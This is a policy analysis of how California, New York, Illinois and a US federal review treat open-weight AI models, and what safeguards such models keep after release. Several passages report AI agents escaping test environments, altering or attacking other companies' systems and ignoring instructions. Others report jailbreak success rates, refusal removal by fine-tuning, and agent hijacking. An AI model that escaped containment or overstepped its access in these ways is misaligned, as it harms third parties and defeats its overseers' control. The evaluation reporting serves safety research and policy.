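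### SB 1047 and the trouble with copies

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Newsom vetoed it. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. The Future of Privacy Forum records the objection that such a kill switch was technically infeasible and would obstruct open-source development.

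That objection was much weaker by the time of the vote, because amendments had limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled. An open-weight developer would not have had to be able to shut down copies that other people ran on their own servers.

The final bill generally left the original developer responsible for a modified copy of its model unless someone had fine-tuned that copy with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its modified copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed such a risk. As with the EU's one-third test, fine-tuning that only removes a model's refusals would have fallen far below the threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible.

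Open-weight developers therefore feared that they would be liable for what others did with their models. Brooks (2024) warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill could suppress open releases that researchers and small businesses relied on. Brooks was then head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that critics expected the liability to discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights, which would hurt startups that couldn't afford to train their own models. Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, a startup investor, that he supported open source.

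SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the ease of fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to worry about open weights. But closed developers could have met that standard more easily because they control who fine-tunes their models. The bill would have burdened open-weight developers more than closed ones, whereas the escape-route argument depends on open-weight developers having the lighter burden.

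In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53 then dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown duty, its duties before training, its compulsory audits and its fines tied to the cost of training. SB 53 also has no rule against releasing a dangerous model and no general duty of care for modified copies.

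New York narrowed its law similarly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version the legislature first passed prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The replacement text drops that prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment replaced a compute-based test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

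### Illinois, and laws on AI content

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement revives an idea from SB 1047. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

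Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, so publishing weights should count as deployment there too. An auditor can check an open-weight developer's testing and records as easily as a closed developer's, but has more to inspect after a closed model's release, such as whether the developer monitors accounts as it promised.

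State laws on AI-generated content can be harder to reconcile with open weights. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of popular image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in what their systems produce. If a maker licenses its system to another company, the contract must require the company to keep the marking function, and the maker must revoke the licence if it learns that the company has removed the function. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive open-source licence has no practical way to revoke it.

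The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a commentary on a bill to revise the act, makes the same complaint about licensing. It says anyone with the weights could remove the marking step in an afternoon. The bill would require marks only "to the extent it is technically feasible", which the commentary calls the real escape hatch. Such wording could in effect exempt open weights without mentioning them.

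Another California law, AB 853, applies to the sites that distribute weights. As enacted in 2025, it prohibits them, starting in January 2027, from knowingly offering generators that don't place the required marks on their output. The law deals with content labelling, not catastrophic risk, but it shows that a state can regulate a download site when the developer is out of reach.

### A Chinese model on a Californian server

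Suppose a Chinese laboratory with $800 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uploads the weights to a public library. A San Francisco company that has no contract with the laboratory downloads the weights and sells access to the model.

On paper, the laboratory is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. The law requires it to publish a framework and a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of any critical incidents it discovers. It may already have done some of this work, since *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the dangers listed in SB 53 directly parallel those in the framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee.

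From January, the laboratory would have much the same duties under New York law if the model is deployed or operating even partly in that state. A single copy on a New York server might be enough to meet that condition. The laboratory would also have to file a statement naming its main owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

The San Francisco company that hosts the model has almost no obligations under either law. It has not trained a frontier model, so it is not a frontier developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* confirms that SB 53 and RAISE impose obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors. The company does not have to filter requests, keep records of misuse or check that the laboratory published its framework. It may report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services,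 as any member of the public may, but doesn't have to. Fine-tuning the model wouldn't change the company's obligations unless it used an enormous amount of compute.

New York's law sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without the required filing. The clause is more naturally read as covering only large frontier developers, since only they have a duty to file, but read alone it could include someone who hosts the model.

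California can fine the laboratory up to $1 million per violation, but only if its Attorney General wins a lawsuit. The court would need to find that the laboratory had enough connection with California, and a download page open to everyone is a weaker connection than an API sold to Californian customers or a contract with the host. If the state won, it would struggle, as the EU would, to collect from a laboratory with no local assets or income. New York's penalty for failing to file would reach $365,000 after a year and would be hard to collect for the same reason.

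The lab could also challenge the law. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that bills like California's and New York's impose costs far beyond the state's borders, and so risk violating the constitutional limit on state laws that burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's law may be more likely to survive a challenge because it covers only models developed or operating in the state. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

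If the laboratory earned only $200 million a year, it would still owe California the basic transparency report and incident reports, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. SB 53 also does not regulate the model's host, the party California can most easily reach. Even if the laboratory ignored every duty, the state could not use SB 53 to make the San Francisco company hosting the model take it down.

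### Enforcement so far

No public enforcement action under these laws appears to have targeted an open-weight developer. Only California's law was in force in 2026, and the main case there concerns a closed developer, OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, the California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

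Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California's SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law treats losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and treats financial damage as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company asked the state in August to make the law tougher.

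California sued OpenAI in November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate containment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

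Those older laws have no compute threshold and are not limited to developers, so California could try to use them against a smaller open-weight developer or a host. But the claims against OpenAI concern the company's own tests and statements. To hold an open-weight developer responsible for what a stranger did with a downloaded copy, the state would have to show that publishing the weights was unlawful or that the developer had misrepresented the model's safety.

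## Why did the US federal model review leave out open models?

The White House has not publicly explained why its review of advanced AI models leaves out open ones. It has not published the review's rules either, so the public knows them only through journalists whose sources attended private briefings or heard about them. Those sources describe a voluntary scheme in which American developers of the most capable closed models give the government access before release. Officials decided on the exemption after Nvidia, startups and several large technology companies campaigned for open weights. The EU and the three states do not exempt open weights from their safety rules for the most capable models, so the federal review supports the first premise of the escape argument more directly than their laws do.

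### From the June order to the August framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the federal effort to that announcement. The White House prepared an executive order but pulled it in May after David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry, as NOTUS reported. Trump signed a similar version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

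The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, and it rules out compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of either kind. The administration must have added the exemption for open models over the next two months.

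Moonshot released Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in July. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the US had no detailed standards yet. American officials also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which the US Trade Representative called a form of intellectual property theft. Reports suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists milder measures that the administration had considered, such as officially advising against using the models or making companies that host them liable for security breaches.

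Opponents of such restrictions published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it, and the 235 signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argued that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. They said open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation as a normal technique.

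Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the last week of July, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to staff from the leading AI companies.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and could endanger national security. It also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed the exemption. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering open models made by American companies.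 The difference matters little for Chinese models, because a voluntary American scheme would not bring them in anyway. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

Officials also told the industry on 4 August that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell.

### What a closed developer agrees to

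A closed developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release, which makes it harder for a developer to complete the review while it is still finishing the model.

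During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. It is unclear whether the limits apply to the government's employees, the company's or both. Limits on government staff would protect the developer from leaks with little disruption to its work, but limits on its own staff could slow its research, since AI developers rely on their own models. Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, according to Willison.

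The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and the White House could interpret the term differently. They expected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to work with the government, but that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to.

An open-weight developer could meet all of these terms about as easily as a closed one. Much of the difficulty in regulating open weights comes from duties that apply after release, such as monitoring for misuse. Before release, all weights are private, and a developer that plans to publish them can still put them in a secure environment for a month. The review may even be more useful for an open model, because nobody can recall the weights if officials discover a danger later.

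The exemption is also awkward to apply because officials have to decide whether a model is closed before the developer has released it in any form. Mistral sold access to Large 4 for several weeks before it published the weights. If an American developer planned to do the same with a state-of-the-art model, officials could exempt the model from the start or treat it as closed until the weights were published. Nobody outside the briefings knows which they would do. If a promise to publish is enough, a developer could avoid the review by promising to publish the weights and then delaying.

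### How a voluntary review can bind

Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute, either existing or newly passed by Congress, to lawfully make the review compulsory. The order does not rely on any statute, but the government has other ways to make companies cooperate.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them temporarily unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested this. OpenAI had not broken any rule, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models. The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the US now has a de facto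 licensing system.

Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter essay, points out that participation can become a competitive advantage because the government helps choose who gets early access. The benchmark is classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Industry executives have acknowledged that a company that skips the review takes a risk if someone later finds a safety problem.

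Open-weight developers avoid this pressure under the framework, but the exemption does not protect them from the government's other powers. Officials considered using such powers against Chinese models, for example.

The review is still a narrow safety rule. The order's benchmark covers hacking, and the public accounts do not mention any safeguard that a developer must adopt. A closed developer therefore faces the delay, the security arrangements and a possible request from officials to slow its launch, but it does not have to make its model refuse more requests. If users leave closed models because of refusals, this review is unlikely to be the cause.

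### Is it pointless to test weights that people can change?

A common argument for exempting open models is that anyone who downloads one can remove its safety training, sometimes within minutes, so criminals would use a different version from the one the government approved.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, replies that fine-tuning or distillation can also remove a closed model's safeguards. He thinks the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. His comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a closed developer can reject a fine-tuning job or shut an account, which an open-weight developer cannot do.

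If safety training is easy to remove from open models, officials have a reason to test those models without it rather than exempt them. The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, and a model that can break into a server still has that skill after someone trains out its refusals. Testers could remove the refusals themselves and examine the version that an attacker would have. MacCarthy gives an example from Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus for a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the instructions would have worked.

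The journalist Tony Peng objects that bans on open weights cannot work, because copies spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding users would obey. This is a serious problem once a model has been published, but a much smaller one while an American model is under review and its developer still holds the only copies. MacCarthy thinks even a ban after publication would have some effect, because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. He would also make safety compliance a condition of access to the US market.

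### Queues, capture and competition

Sacks opposes government review in general. In August he wrote that an AI regulator would create long queues for testing and handicap the US against China. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that cars and restaurants face safety rules and still have plenty of competition, and that China already has stricter rules than the US on labelling AI-generated content.

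The queue argument does not justify exempting only open models, since closed models would wait in the same queue. It would be stronger for open weights if the government reviewed every small company that published a model, but the framework covers only state-of-the-art models and sets a 30-day limit.

Sacks also accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of seeking regulatory capture. He means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules it can easily follow but startups and open-source developers can't. Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". This argument gives a reason to favour open models, which let customers avoid depending on a few suppliers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

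That worry probably explains the exemption better than the technical argument about altered weights. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they "overshot" by also winning an exemption from safety review. A month's delay might hurt a startup more than it hurts OpenAI, but reviewing only models above a capability threshold would spare nearly all startups, whether or not they published weights.

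### Amodei's case for testing both

Amodei answered the industry letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. The ban would do nothing to prevent this either, because those governments could do it without releasing anything.

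Amodei asked for stricter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would cover cyber and biological dangers, and whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He suspects that open weights carry more risk, but he wants tests to determine whether they do.

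He also rejected the letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The balance could be different for software, because a defender with the same model may be able to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. The letter's argument is therefore more convincing for the hacking risks that the federal review covers than for the biological risks it mostly leaves aside.

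MacCarthy reaches a similar conclusion from how models have behaved. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that model from the same rigorous tests. Security researchers found that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

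The exemption may have made little difference to Meta, because Ramkumar's sources doubted that the review would cover even its closed models. More generally, the exemption matters only for open models that would otherwise qualify as state-of-the-art. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that, as of August, open models did not yet offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models.

Removing the exemption might therefore change less than its critics hope. An open model that matched a closed one's hacking skills some months later might no longer count as state-of-the-art, as could also happen under the EU's test for leaving the systemic-risk class. A fixed threshold would still cover that model, and Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable" is closer to a fixed threshold. But such a threshold would also cover more developers each year as dangerous skills became cheaper to train, which would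 make Sacks's queues more likely.

Testing American models would not be enough, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Who would gain

Most of the people and companies in this dispute had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Compulsory tests could slow its open-weight rivals, and measures against chip sales and distillation would hurt the Chinese ones in particular. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies, including itself, and give smaller ones an advantage. An exemption for less capable models would do that, though it would not help a rival that published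 a frontier model. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models is more persuasive because, as he acknowledged, a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition.

Nvidia publishes its own models and sells the chips that run everyone else's, so it benefits when more organisations run AI themselves. It would lose sales under the chip controls Amodei wants. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that customers use to run open models. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and many venture-backed startups build their products on cheap open weights.

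OpenAI took both sides. It sells closed models, and in July it was warning policymakers about powerful open ones, according to Axios. But it also publishes an open model, GPT-OSS, and later signed the letter defending open weights. A spokesperson called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly but did not explain how the framework would treat open ones.

### Does the exemption still stand?

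The exemption appears to be in force in December 2026, but nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can confirm that. Because the exemption is unpublished, officials could also end it without telling the public. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from left and right asked for its release that month, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

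The review's secrecy could hurt the developers that the exemption is supposed to help. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. If officials later extend the review to open models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will already know how it works.

Neither of the documents signed at the White House on 29 September visibly changed the exemption. One was an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The other, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a one-page agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls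 for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

Meta and Nvidia publish weights, and Basu's account mentions no separate terms for open models, so American open-weight developers may take on more under the accord than under the August framework. But Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which leaves each company to enforce it on itself, and no Chinese developer signed. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

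### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the framework with a public law, but the main proposals have given little indication of how they would treat open weights.

The most ambitious is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly audits for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, all of which mainly sell closed models. The article doesn't mention an exemption for open weights. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. If the block covered the laws in California, New York and Illinois, it would suspend the main American safety laws that treat publishing weights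 as deployment. Open-weight developers would then have lighter duties than they have now, unless the federal audits covered them.

On 23 July, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which takes its requirements for audits and transparency reports by frontier developers from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An open-weight developer could comply with either requirement, as it can with the similar state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

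In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text, and Stan's account does not mention open weights.

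If the Senate bill covered open and closed models alike, it could burden open-weight developers more, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. A closed developer could answer officials' concerns by adding filters, restricting access or promising to watch for misuse, while an open-weight developer would have to show that its model was safe enough without these measures, or not publish it. If the bill instead copied the August framework's definition of a covered model, the government could block a closed model but would have no power under the same law to stop a developer from publishing an equally dangerous open-weight model.

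## What safeguards can an open-weight model carry?

An open-weight model carries only the protections that its developer builds into the weights. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2026 Anthropic removed most refusals from a leading Chinese model for about $4,400. A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Researchers have had good results with this on small models in biology, but it is poorly suited to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. The second premise of the escape argument, that open-weight models carry weaker safeguards, is therefore well supported for downloaded copies.

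### Why the protections stay behind

A closed service's filters are separate programs on the developer's servers. Model weights don't include such programs, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without those filters. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on a running service, so people who download the weights get only the training.

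Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves in place most of the knowledge the model needs to answer dangerous requests. The developer shows the model many such requests and rewards it for declining them, which teaches it when to withhold an answer. The habit of refusing is stored in the same parameters as everything else, and anyone who has the model file can alter them. Removing the habit takes little further training, since the user doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming.

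Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of model versions on Hugging Face from which somebody has deliberately removed them.

### What government testers measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. CAISI sent the models plainly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

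Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, did much better on a similar test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

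GLM-5.2 no longer refused when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each task could last up to 300 turns, and the model never refused. A hospital's security team might need such help to test its own servers, but a criminal can get the same help by leaving out the motive.

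GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so some of that detail may have been wrong.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and accessed the American models through their APIs, with the same filters the public gets. This is the right comparison for user-side escape because it compares what a downloader gets with what a paying customer gets. It is a poor guide to which company trains refusals better, since the American results include the filters. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

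GLM-5.2's resistance to agent hijacking should remain after people download the model. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an agent reading it for a user obeys them. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. People who run their own copy have good reason to keep this protection because it protects them, unlike the safeguards that fail after release, which restrain whoever controls the model.

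Moonshot's Kimi K3 was less restrained than its American rivals and also less capable at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American companies' filters to measure the models' full capabilities, so an ordinary customer might get less hacking help from one of those stronger models than from K3.

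### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it finished its safety work and gave selected security partners access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so their choice of tests and wording deserves some suspicion, but their measurements are specific enough for others to check.

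Fasano and colleagues placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in a simulated world and tried three simple techniques for getting past its refusals, running each variant 50 times. The techniques worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. They report that none succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the results, that two of the three cannot be attempted through Anthropic's API, because Anthropic doesn't give users the control over the model that these techniques require. The technique with the 64% success rate needs no such control, and Claude resisted it. So part of the gap between the models comes from Z.ai's weaker protection against ordinary prompts, which it could improve, and the rest comes from publishing the weights.

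The 100% figure is for a copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic altered, using about 2,200 hours of computing on AI chips. The original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered copy refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do the same for about $1,200. According to Vonk, other people put modified versions online within days of the release.

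Removing refusals matters only if the model can do something dangerous without them. Anthropic and CAISI, which published its own assessment on 17 September, give different impressions of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models:

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
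| Full hijack of a program, 100 tasks in open-source projects | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, with credit for partial exploits | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier, while CAISI used the best American score. They also count differently, since CAISI takes the best of three attempts. Overall, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by about four months in hacking. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 also scored well below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on building exploits, at 54.4% against 78.0%.

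In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also worry legitimate users.

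Some observers think the alarm is exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, notes that Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. That was reassuring in July, but GLM-5.3, released a month later, built complete exploits on the same benchmark. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, objected on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). His objection concerns how much harm weak safeguards lead to and does not challenge Anthropic's figures on removing them.

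GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker would have to rent. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

### How much developers check before they publish

In their July 2025 report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues compared what developers did before release. They describe these practices:

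- Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, rated them on an internal scale of dangerous abilities and warned that Claude Opus 4 might give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. It did not disclose the exact tests or thresholds.
- OpenAI said it would put its planned open-weight model through its Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for assessing severe risks, and then delayed the release over safety concerns.
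- Meta had a safety framework but released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against it. The framework did not commit the company to publishing one.
- Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type in, with no tests of dangerous abilities.
- DeepSeek released an updated R1 with minimal constraints, although it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

The contrast between DeepSeek and Anthropic is striking but imprecise, because a model can do well on general benchmarks without being better at biology. The comparison is also more than a year old and covers published policies more than how models behave. Z.ai's delay and the extra safety training in Meta's Muse Spark Open suggest that some open-weight developers have become more careful. Still, the open-weight developers on the list differ from one another almost as much as open developers differ from closed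 ones. A law requiring every developer to test its models could narrow these differences.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed that people would remove the refusals from gpt-oss, so before publishing the weights in August 2025 it made the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained one copy on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It trained another on hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

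OpenAI then compared these copies with existing models. Both copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the "High" danger level in its framework. The biology copy was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not substantially increase the danger, and released it.

Training an open-weight model to stop refusing and then measuring what it can do is a better test than counting its refusals, because an attacker could remove them the same way. The result still depends on how well the testers imitate an attacker. Someone with better training methods might get more out of the same weights a year later, when OpenAI can no longer take them back.

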